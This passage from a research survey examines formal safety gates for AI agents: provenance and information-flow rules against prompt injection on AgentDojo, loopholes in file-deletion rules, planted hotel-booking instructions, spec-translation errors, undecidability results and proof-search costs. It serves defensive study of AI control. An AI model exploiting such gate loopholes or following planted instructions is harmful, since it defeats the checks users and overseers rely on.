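Even so, the provenance rules lowered task success by 21.2 points compared with no gate. Of the 485 attack-free runs, 151 included a rejection under the provenance rules, and the agent completed only 36 of those. Under the information-flow rules, 287 runs included a rejection, and the agent completed only 10 of those. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer agents may well recover from rejections more often. In customer-service trials with newer models, the same system raised task success slightly.

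Finer rules also take more work to write. If a user asks an agent to "delete the largest file", the agent has to get the file's name from a listing that an attacker may have influenced. Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that recomputes which file in the listing is the largest and compares it with the agent's choice. That rule had two loopholes. If the agent listed the files again after the deletion, the second-largest file became a permitted target. If a search result contained only the attacker's file, that file counted as the largest. A further rule closed both loopholes by forbidding the deletion if any listing in the context points to a different file.

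The rules also could not evaluate price limits or ratings. In one travel task, the user wanted a well-rated hotel in Paris below a price limit, and the planted instruction was to book the most expensive one for the same dates. In a few runs without the built-in defence, the rules let that booking through.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft wrote the information-flow rules that Palumbo and colleagues tested, and the Microsoft group's own experiments show why those rules stop so many harmless tasks. The group's agent, FIDES, labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the restrictions on each piece apply to the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. A text based on both trusted and untrusted data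 is also labeled untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output. The labels therefore mark everything the model writes as depending on everything it has read, so a single untrusted email taints all the model's later decisions. Under these rules, an ordinary agent can't take consequential actions after reading its mail.

FIDES avoids some of this by hiding untrusted data from the model. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, or to a second language model that has no tools and so cannot act on any instructions in the text.

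How well this works depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data turns out to be. If S(d) is the set of call sequences that solve the task when the data is d, the task is data-independent when

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

This definition leads to three categories of task:

- Data-independent: "Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack." The agent passes the emails on without reading them.
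- Data-independent with a query: "Summarise my top three emails and send the summary." The calls are still fixed, but the second model has to read the emails.
- Data-dependent: "If one of my top three emails asks for a meeting, create the calendar entry." The agent can't know its next call until it has learned something from the emails.

The gate blocks the last kind because untrusted text would decide what the agent does next, as in a prompt injection. FIDES can get around this by restricting the second model's answer to yes or no. The policy can then let the agent act on that answer, since a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

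The next table shows the percentage of tasks in each part of AgentDojo that are data-dependent, and the percentage that each agent completed when there were no attacks. Both agents used GPT-4o, and the averages weight the four parts equally.

| | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no gate | Ordinary agent, gate | FIDES, no gate | FIDES, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
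| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | 25.4 | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

With the gate, the ordinary agent completes half as many tasks. Most of the lost tasks are in banking and Slack, where data-dependent tasks are common. Travel is an exception because the policy lets many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as nothing confidential leaks. Palumbo and colleagues applied the rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, so their 33.2 per cent figure corresponds to the ordinary agent here, not FIDES.

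FIDES with the gate completes 34.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent without a gate, but the gate's rejections account for only 10.6 of those points. The other 23.7 are lost even with the gate off. GPT-4o often mixed up the names of variables or failed to query them. This part of the loss shrinks with better models. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES without the gate came within 6.3 per cent of the ordinary agent, and its completion rate on travel tasks with the gate rose from 41 to 68 per cent.

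Better models help less with the rejections themselves. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says. The file is untrusted, so the gate correctly blocks the payment under that specification. These harmless payments are lost to conservatism, and recovering them requires a different specification or better labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted everywhere if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every email body was untrusted, even one from a verified coworker. A company that can authenticate its senders could label more of its data as trusted and lose fewer tasks.

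A third approach is to write separate rules for each task. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) treats everything the agent has read as database records and requires the arguments of a call to come from particular records. If a user wants to buy the same T-shirt again, the product number in the shopping cart must come from the T-shirt's row in the user's order history. When the gate rejects a call, it returns the condition that failed and the records the agent may use. Across four benchmarks, this method cut the attack success rate from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent, and task success rose by up to 12.7 per cent.

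So a precise enough rule check need not reduce capability, at least on these benchmarks. But the precision came from having a separate policy for each type of request. A language model drafted most of these policies from a few hand-written examples, and the researchers checked them by hand. An assistant that accepts any request would constantly need new rules, and a person or a system would have to write them correctly.

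### Translating rules into formal language

Most people state their rules in ordinary language, and few can read a formal specification. A language model can translate the rules, but a wrong translation can still be a valid formula, and the gate will enforce it. Suppose the family wants hotels with a rating of at least 7. If the translation requires more than 7, the gate rejects every hotel rated exactly 7, and the family has fewer to choose from. If the translation requires only one hotel to reach 7, the gate accepts hotels rated below 7 on the other nights.

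*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models make such mistakes. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions of planning problems with correct translations into PDDL, a standard language for automated planning. The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. An algorithm checks whether two translations describe the same problem, even if they use different names or leave obvious facts unstated. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. The best model with extra training on the task described the right problem in 34.2 per cent of its translations.

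Dantas and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. They report a similar pattern for temporal logic, where leading models write valid formulas more than 90 per cent of the time, but the formulas often don't capture the intended meaning. They found no study of open-ended tasks in which the meaning was wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

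The PDDL figures make the problem look worse than it is now. The models tested date from 2024, and Zuo and colleagues found that many of the errors came from declaring types for objects in problems that don't use types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored those declarations. Models now do far better on a narrower task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six models on translating goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six were right more than 92 per cent of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent.

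Even 96 per cent accuracy is low for a policy with many clauses. If a model translates each clause correctly with probability 0.96, and errors are independent, it has about a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) of translating a 20-clause policy without error.

Automatic checks catch only some of the errors. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, built a loop in which a model translates a description, several programs test the result, a second model compares it with the original text, and the first model can repair it up to twice. A translation could pass every check and still differ from the reference version. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also had high pass rates but less reliable agreement with the reference, especially for problems with durations and quantities. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a test for equal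 meaning exists only for some types of problem, and the comparison is stricter for the rest.

Mathematicians face the same difficulty with autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests it on 227 statements from university textbooks, checking separately whether Lean accepts each translation as well formed and whether the translation makes the same claim as the book. Eighteen of the statements were false as written or had lost context when the researchers extracted them, and a faithful translation would preserve these flaws. Company policies are probably no more careful than textbooks, so even a perfect translator would produce some flawed specifications.

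Contradictory assumptions are a particularly dangerous flaw for a gate because they make a statement trivially true, like a safety claim about a call with no possible outcomes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses automatic checkers to search collections of Lean problems for such statements and for statements with counterexamples, but finds that many defects can be spotted only by a reader who understands what the statement should mean.

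For Datalog policies, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the original text has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. A missing rule lets harmful actions through, while an unjustified rule blocks harmless ones. They also keep translation out of the running system, so people approve a policy before the agent starts and FORGE does not write new rules for each request. This protects the guarantee, but one policy then has to serve requests that nobody foresaw.

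Stronger languages make this approval harder, since anyone can read an allowlist but few families could check a page of Lean. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the parties to a contract have to understand what they are agreeing to, but leave how to ensure this to later work.

### Concepts that resist definition

Some rules are hard to formalise even for an expert. "The agent must never cause harm" looks short in temporal logic:

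G ¬harm

The main difficulty is defining "harm". A surgeon's cut injures a patient who will be better off for it, so the definition has to specify what to compare the outcome with. An agent that books the last room in a hotel leaves another family without one, so it also has to specify whose losses count. To apply the definition, the world model has to predict effects on people's lives, which is much harder than predicting a payment.

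Designers therefore use stand-ins that a computer can check, such as a spending limit, a list of recipients or a ban on deleting files. Each stand-in blocks some actions the user would want and allows some they would not. The 2,000 EUR limit blocks a 2,010 EUR trip that the family would have paid for, and it allows a cheap trip that they would hate.

A partial answer is to appoint a judge. The specification can then set out who decides, on what evidence, and what follows from the decision, instead of defining the concept. The gate checks that the decision is on record. The hotel ratings in the travel contract work like this, with a language model as the judge. Summers and colleagues do the same for an agent that uploads code. Under their rule, a language model judges whether a file contains a secret key. The rest of the check is deterministic, including whether the model judged the same file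 that the agent is uploading. For more serious questions, the judge could be a doctor, a lawyer or a safety engineer.

The gate can then prove that the judge approved, but not that the judge was right. The rules around the judgment also matter. The travel contract fixes each hotel's rating once, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. Palumbo and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement in a system that looks up drug information. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before each session, and after a rejection the gate returned an instruction to repeat the request until it was approved. All 15 runs complied with the policy and gave the right medical answer. But the experiment tested whether agents can follow an approval procedure, and an approval that anyone can get by asking often enough is little evidence that access is appropriate.

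Judges also reintroduce a kind of error that formal rules avoid. A classifier might estimate a 70 per cent chance that a file is harmless, but a Datalog rule needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to set a threshold. A strict threshold reduces capability. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, only about 67 per cent of harmless tasks that need 20 judgments will avoid a wrong rejection. A lenient threshold makes it easier for attackers to find an input that the judge wrongly accepts.

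Human experts may be harder to fool, but they are slow, so appointing them as judges suits decisions that are rare or reusable. One doctor can approve a dosing rule that a gate then applies thousands of times, and one rating of a hotel can serve every guest who accepts the same judge.

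## Do impossibility theorems show that a provably safe agent must be less capable?

Several papers argue that even if the specification is exactly right, a provably safe agent must be less capable than an unrestricted one, because of limits on computation and proof that mathematicians discovered between the 1930s and the 1950s. The theorems that establish these limits show that a sound gate for programs in a general-purpose language must reject some safe programs. But most of the theorems concern certifying a whole program or AI system in advance, which is harder than checking one action, and none of them shows how much capability is lost.

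### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how somebody wrote it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Let φₓ be the function that program x computes, and let P be the set of functions that count as safe. If P contains the functions of some programs but not of others, then:

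no algorithm answers "is φₓ in P?" correctly for every x

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper that vets programs written by an AI assistant. The only forbidden operation is opening a safe. For any program M, one can write a new program that first runs M and then opens the safe. The new program avoids the forbidden operation exactly when M never stops, so an algorithm that could vet every program would also solve the halting problem.

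Even a short, readable program can be hard to vet. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem in November 2026.

Under Rice's theorem, an algorithm can still decide behavioural properties for a limited class of programs, or properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the forbidden instruction. Someone can also prove that one particular program is safe.

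### What a gate that checks proofs gives up

A gate that checks proofs, like the Airlock, escapes Rice's theorem because it only has to check the proof it is given, but it rejects safe actions for which nobody supplies one. If the actions are programs in a general-purpose language, every such gate has this cost. Pérez-Acle proves that for any sound gate with a verifier n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that the gate never accepts. The program, q, works as follows:

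1. It contains a copy of the verifier and has access to its own code.
2. It tries every possible proof in turn, looking for one that the verifier would accept as showing that q is safe.
3. If it finds one, it opens the safe.

If an acceptable proof existed, q would find it and open the safe, so the gate would have accepted an unsafe program, which a sound gate never does. So no acceptable proof exists, and q searches forever without opening anything. The gate therefore rejects a safe program, which is a loss to missing proofs in the terms used earlier.

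Losing q takes away nothing useful, though, because from outside q behaves exactly like an empty loop, which almost any gate could accept. More generally, a safe program never reaches an instruction to open the safe, so a programmer can delete that instruction without changing what the program does. The shortened program is easy to prove safe. When the ban covers one recognisable operation, then, the gate rejects some safe programs, but other programs that behave the same way can be proved safe.

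This trick doesn't work for every rule. Pérez-Acle also considers a confidentiality rule that requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. No single instruction breaks that rule, so there is nothing to delete. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of finite evidence can confirm compliance for every program that follows the rule, or violation for every program that breaks it.

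Most agents' actions are much simpler than programs. To book a hotel, the travel agent has to prove something about a sum and a few records. Undecidability matters for a gate on actions when an action amounts to running arbitrary code, as it may for a coding agent, or when the contract is rich enough to encode undecidable questions, as in the result by Ciliberto and colleagues described earlier. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates on tool calls. According to Pérez-Acle's summary, Ray finds that a deterministic gate can enforce a rule against forbidden behaviour if it can recognise whether the history so far complies.

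Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a stronger claim about single actions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a long string of random digits has high complexity. Hasan concludes that beyond some complexity, no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases. But the proof shows only that, for large n, a verifier cannot prove the combined statement "x complies and K(x) > n", because it cannot prove that K(x) > n. For example, if a payment record included a million random digits as a reference number, no fixed verifier could prove that the digits were random, but it could still easily prove that the amount was below 2,000 EUR.

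### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, aim directly at capability. They prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- Safety: the system never makes a false claim. It either answers correctly or abstains.
- Trust: people assume that the system is safe.
- General intelligence: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a non-zero chance of solving it too.

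Their first task is to say whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. In the simplest case, the system A is deterministic and always gives an answer, which may be "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan build a program G that runs A on G's own code:

if A(G) = "well-behaved", loop forever; otherwise, stop

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose A answers "well-behaved". Then G loops forever, so the answer is false.
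2. A is safe, so it doesn't give that answer.
3. G therefore takes the other branch and stops, which makes it well-behaved.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and so has a short proof that G is well-behaved. A cannot give that answer, so it is not generally intelligent.

The full proof, in which G takes a record of A's computation as part of its input, also covers systems that use randomness or may never answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another. In a version with a time limit T, a proof of constant length shows that a certain program won't stop within T steps, but a safe system that runs for slightly less than T steps must answer "don't know". They also relax safety so that the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the truth. If such a system always finishes, it still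 abstains on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

The theorem's relevance to gated agents depends on its definitions. It uses "safety" to mean accuracy, not the absence of harm, and the 2026 revision that Pérez-Acle cites is titled *Limitations on accurate, trusted, human-level reasoning*. A gated travel agent can reason incorrectly and still be safe, as long as no forbidden booking goes through. The theorem applies more directly to the gate's verifier, or to an agent whose actions are claims, such as one that certifies software.

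Safety is also not the reason that A fails on G, because an unsafe system does no better than a safe one. In the simple case, A fails even if it is free to give any answer. If it answers "well-behaved", G loops, and if it answers "not well-behaved", G stops, so both answers are wrong. If it answers "don't know", it hasn't solved the problem.

In the simple case, a person doesn't need to trust that A is safe either, because they can run A on G and see what happens. In the full proof, the person has to assume A is safe, because G has infinitely many possible inputs and no finite number of runs can settle the question. Without that assumption, the person has no proof, so A no longer falls short of the person on this problem, but A is no more capable than before.

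A different system could answer correctly about G, but Panigrahy and Sharan reply that it would have its own version of G. That is true, but each such program has to be built around the particular system it defeats. They describe their results as worst-case and accept that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system itself may not be far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose.

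### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that verifiably safe general AI is structurally impossible. In the paper, a general AI is a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction, and an adequate verifier must be sound, complete and fast for every such system.

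For a fixed system with unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem. Real hardware is finite, so Gumbau Mezquita also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, and infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite structure, although the search may take impossibly long.

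A developer, however, needs a guarantee for one system, not an algorithm that works for every system. A single proof can sometimes cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. For example, the proof that a travel agent stays within its budget works for any number of hotels.

The second half of the argument concerns change. Let Φ(x) be the program that x turns into when it next modifies itself. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and some technical conditions hold, then no algorithm can decide membership of this set:

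{x : φₓ ∈ P ⇔ φ_Φ(x) ∈ P}

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and calls such a system narrow.

By that definition, an AI that could do every human job would be narrow if its behaviour were fixed. The conclusion also goes further than the theorem, which rules out a single algorithm that works for all starting programs but doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, an assistant might learn about a new city every day and make all its payments through a budget check that it cannot alter. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but a short induction would prove that it will never exceed the budget.

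The assistant's budget check is a gate that certifies each action, not the agent, so the agent can rewrite itself freely as long as it cannot rewrite or bypass the gate. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such designs. Restricting which modifications are allowed can remove the obstruction but also prevents some self-improvement, and requiring proofs stops the agent from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

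The difficulty comes back when the action awaiting approval is a change to the agent and the new version will run without a gate. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) puts the trade-off between safety and capability into two conditions. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposed change if it is dangerous, and let TPRₙ be the chance that it accepts the change if it is beneficial. The conditions are:

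Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

One condition keeps the total risk bounded, and the other lets the system keep improving. The paper proves that some kinds of gate cannot meet both conditions and constructs others that can.

### Worst-case hardness

Even when an algorithm for verifying safety exists, it may be too slow to use. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying the safety of a policy, a rule that gives an output for every input, is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a short counterexample proves that the answer is "no". The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time on some cases.

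Yao's proof starts with a logical formula F that has m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy from it:

π(x) = a safe output if F(x) is true, and an unsafe output if F(x) is false

The policy is safe on all 2ᵐ inputs exactly when F is true for all values of its variables. Checking whether a formula has that property is coNP-complete, so verifying policies is at least as hard.

The proof assumes that the AI system can represent any such formula, that "safe" means safe on every possible input, and that checking any single output is quick. Because checking is quick, a gate can evaluate F(x) before each action and block the action if the result is false. The gated policy is then safe on every input, even if nobody knows whether F is always true. With 60 variables, there are about a billion billion possible inputs, but the gate evaluates F on only one of them per action. The gate also doesn't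 reduce the agent's capability here, since it blocks only unsafe outputs.

Real actions are not always that easy to judge, because harm can depend on what happens much later. A gate that must rule out every bad future can face a hard search even for a single action. Yao's theorem does not address this difficulty, because it is about the number of possible inputs.

Yao also argues that the difficulty persists when some errors are acceptable, and gives one in a billion as a realistic tolerance. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. At one in a billion, it applies only to policies with at most 29 input bits, and a computer can test all of their roughly 540 million or fewer possible inputs. For larger policies, which the proof doesn't cover at that tolerance, about 3 billion randomly chosen tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence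 that the error rate is below one in a billion.

Random tests offer little protection against someone who deliberately picks the worst input, which is partly why Yao defends worst-case analysis. A capable system with the wrong goals would look for the rare cases that a test misses. This is a good reason to insist on soundness, but we can infer little about capability from it. An agent trying to finish a task benefits from choosing actions that are easy to prove safe, so it will face the hardest cases only if the task leaves no alternative.

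*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects similar results. One is that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. These results are also about whole systems, but a gate can treat the network as a black box and check the actions it proposes.

Pérez-Acle measured how often the obstruction arises in programs that weren't designed to cause it. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, methods that answer only when they have conclusive evidence settled the safety question for 98.2 per cent. For confidentiality, the same methods settled only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status was known. In a separate sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every one known to be unsafe. However, every checker that stopped before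 the full time limit was wrong about the program built to defeat it. Real agents don't write random programs, so these percentages are not estimates for them, but they show that typical cases can be much easier to check than the worst case.

### Designs that are easy to verify

Engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can choose what to build. Pérez-Acle states this reply formally. Let O be the programs that the gate must accept, S all the safe programs, and A the ones that the gate does accept. The gate does its job if:

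O ⊆ A ⊆ S

If O includes every safe program, no gate can do this in general. But if O is a family that a program can recognise from the text alone, such as programs that load a number and return it, a gate can do it easily. The Linux verifier for eBPF programs works this way.

Another option is to limit how long programs may run. In principle, a checker can then settle every case by running the program up to the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take about that long on some programs. A faster checker has to abstain or make mistakes. The developer can instead run the program in isolation and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

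Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build AI systems only from machines that are guaranteed to stop. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes safety decidable for each finite system but not for all of them at once. The objection matters to someone building a universal certifier, but much less to an engineer with one system to verify. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes physical limits, enforced in hardware, that hold whatever the software does.

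Restrictions can reduce capability much more than the theorems require. Pérez-Acle examined every model of a certain kind with three, four and five states, which are small enough for an algorithm to classify perfectly. A crude rule that rejects any model containing the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state models but only 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, a rule against publishing anything accepted 35.3 and 10.9 per cent respectively. These losses came entirely from choosing rules that were simple to check, not from undecidability.

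### A loss without a size

The theorems show that every sound gate of the relevant kind rejects some safe program. Which program it rejects depends on the gate, because any safe program is accepted by a sound gate that permits only that program. The theorems therefore do not identify any useful task that every provably safe agent must fail. A gate can be extended to permit a particular safe program, but somebody has to know that the program is safe, and the extended gate will still reject other safe programs.

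Pérez-Acle also proves that the set of rejected safe programs is infinite, but this doesn't determine how much capability an agent loses, because an infinite set of programs may include nearly everything users ask for or nothing they ever will. A gate that accepts only programs that load a number and return it rejects infinitely many safe programs, and so does a gate that accepts any program with a valid Lean proof of safety. The first is useless for almost any task, while the second could let an agent do most of its work.

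## How long does it take to find a proof, and what if time runs out?

A proof helps an agent only if it arrives while the action is still worth taking. A gate that applies fixed rules can check an action in less than a millisecond, but published searches for proofs about software have taken from a few seconds to nearly five hours. During a long search, bills grow and rooms sell out, so an action that was safe when proposed may no longer be safe when the proof is ready. Slow proving can therefore reduce what an agent can do even if it eventually finds every proof.

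### Deciding a rule

FORGE, the Datalog gate, only evaluates fixed rules and never searches for a proof. Palumbo and colleagues ran 32 agents at once on τ²-bench's airline tasks and measured a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision at the server, including queuing and updating the record of events. Measured from the agent's program, which also has to send the request and receive the answer, the median was 0.72 milliseconds. When they replayed recorded requests, the server made about 24,000 decisions a second.

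Rejections take up far more time than decisions, because the language model has to respond to each rejection. On AgentDojo, the mean run lasted 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 seconds with the provenance rules and 10.18 seconds with the information-flow rules. The provenance rules lengthened the median run by about 6 per cent, so most of the extra time came from a minority of runs.

### How a prover searches

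A gate that demands proofs can also be quick if a known procedure can decide what must be proved. For example, checking that a 500 EUR payment on top of 900 EUR stays within a 2,000 EUR limit takes only linear arithmetic, which SMT solvers and Lean's automation handle without guesswork. Ciliberto and colleagues expect such tools to handle routine clauses and AI provers to handle the harder ones.

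Solvers become less dependable as the statements grow. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, gives an example in a talk on the language's history. Z3, an SMT solver by Leonardo de Moura, who later started Lean, helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but a small edit to the code could break proofs about whole programs. An agent that relies on a solver for complicated proof obligations may likewise have one call succeed and a slightly different one time out.

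In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq, people build longer proofs from tactics, small programs that turn a goal into simpler goals. For example, an induction tactic reduces a claim about all lists to a claim about the empty list and a claim about adding one element. Goals about software often have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before program C runs, Q holds afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of such a goal from seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a famous correctness proof. To prove it, an expert unfolds a definition and then applies a tactic called wp with a lemma (a statement already proved) about one of the kernel's operations. Two reasoning models identified the goal as coming from seL4 but could not apply wp correctly.

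The hard part of finding a proof is choosing the steps. If every goal allows 10 plausible next steps, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 100 million sequences of eight. A lemma that replaces eight steps with two can therefore make an impractical search easy.

A learned prover uses a language model to decide which proof steps to try. In the seL4 system, Isabelle executes the steps the model proposes, and the system discards any resulting goals that repeat earlier ones or have a counterexample. It ranks the rest by the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the steps so far and continues from the best-ranked ones.

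Other systems have the model write a whole proof at once. *IsabeLLM* (2026) combines a language model with Sledgehammer, a tool that passes Isabelle goals to a set of automated provers. It proved lemmas about a consensus protocol in 94.4 per cent of attempts with the best model and 67.5 per cent with the weakest. An earlier version could prove one lemma only if a person ran a newer Sledgehammer by hand. The new IsabeLLM proved that lemma in 90 per cent of attempts with the best model.

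The simplest design gives the whole problem to a general coding agent. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) let Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 write each proof by any method. Coq checked each attempt and, if it failed, returned the failing step and the remaining goal. The agent could try up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The first attempt succeeded for 79.2 per cent of the lemmas. The mean time per lemma was 321 seconds, but the range was 8.7 seconds to 17,103 seconds (about four and three-quarter hours).

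Two cases from Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, help explain why some proofs are much harder to find than others. Their agents rewrite a function to run faster and prove that the new version always gives the same result. In one case, the agent replaced a list with an array and kept every step of the calculation, so the proof only had to match each array to the list it represents. In the other, the agent replaced a recursive search for the longest increasing subsequence of a list with a table. The old program keeps track of the last element it chose, while the table is organised by position. To prove the two versions equivalent, the agent had to invent a lemma covering every remaining part of the list and every possible previous element. Both tasks were described as "make this function faster", so the request alone doesn't show which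 proof needs a new lemma.

As Ye and colleagues point out, an agent also can't tell from a failed search whether the claim is false or the proof is merely incomplete. If it finds a counterexample, the claim is false and the agent should change its action. Otherwise, it has to choose between searching longer and proposing something easier to prove. Starting over sometimes helps. A second run produced faster versions of 21 of the 54 functions that the first run had failed to speed up, bringing the total to 156 of 189.

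### What machine proofs cost

For most of the history of software verification, people wrote the proofs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, which then had about 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the proof and the rest into tools and libraries. With that much work required, hardly anyone would verify ordinary software, let alone an agent's individual actions.

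Machines can now do much of this work. The prover in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) proved 341 of 660 important seL4 theorems, or 51.67 per cent, with up to 256 attempts per theorem. An earlier system proved 27.06 per cent of a different sample. Proving half the theorems doesn't amount to half of the 20 person-years of work, because people had already worked out which statements to prove.

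Results with newer general-purpose models are much stronger. Kan and colleagues list eight earlier Coq systems with success rates between about 12 and 48 per cent, mostly on easier material than Iris. Kan and colleagues' agent proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, where earlier language-model provers had solved only about one in eight. It also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to Lean. Human proofs of many of these statements are public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

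A proof often costs less than a dollar, but the price depends heavily on the software around the model. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) compares several set-ups on 100 Lean tasks from real software projects, including compilers and type systems. Lwin's own framework gives a coding agent search tools and sends each finished proof to a separate reviewing agent.

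| Model and set-up | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 93 | $69 | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Lwin's framework | 100 | $62 | $0.62 |
| Fable 5, Claude Code | 96 | $157 | $1.64 |
| Fable 5, Claude Code with Lwin's framework | 100 | $350 | $3.50 |
| Fable 5, Numina-Lean-Agent | 86 | $2,011 | $23.38 |

All these runs used the models' low-effort setting. The rules on retries differed, especially for Numina-Lean-Agent, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one component. The scores of 100 also somewhat overstate how many proofs would pass a strict gate, which would have to reject any that rely on more than Lean's standard axioms. Only 88 or 89 of the proofs met that standard. The others used extra assumptions, including unproved lemmas, that were already in the projects' code.

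The cost of finding proofs varies widely. The prover in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) took an average of 165.2 seconds for each verification condition, a formula whose truth shows that part of a program is correct. On its two benchmarks, the mean cost of the proving stage was $0.36 and $1.03, but the medians were only $0.07 and $0.37. A strict time limit would therefore save a lot of money while losing relatively few proofs. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on whether the task can be completed without the actions whose proofs are lost.

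All these figures are for theorems about software. They are a reasonable guide for an agent that wants to run code it has just written, but most bookings and payments require much easier proofs. Nobody can yet quantify that difference for the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend measuring search time, the reuse of lemmas and the share of requests that expire, but leave this to later work.

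Long searches can now reach very hard theorems. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had worked on it in earnest from 6 October to mid-November. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reported that the proof is 17 million lines long and that two independent programs checked it, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. This is good evidence of what six weeks of search can achieve, but only weak evidence that an agent could find the proofs it needs in seconds.

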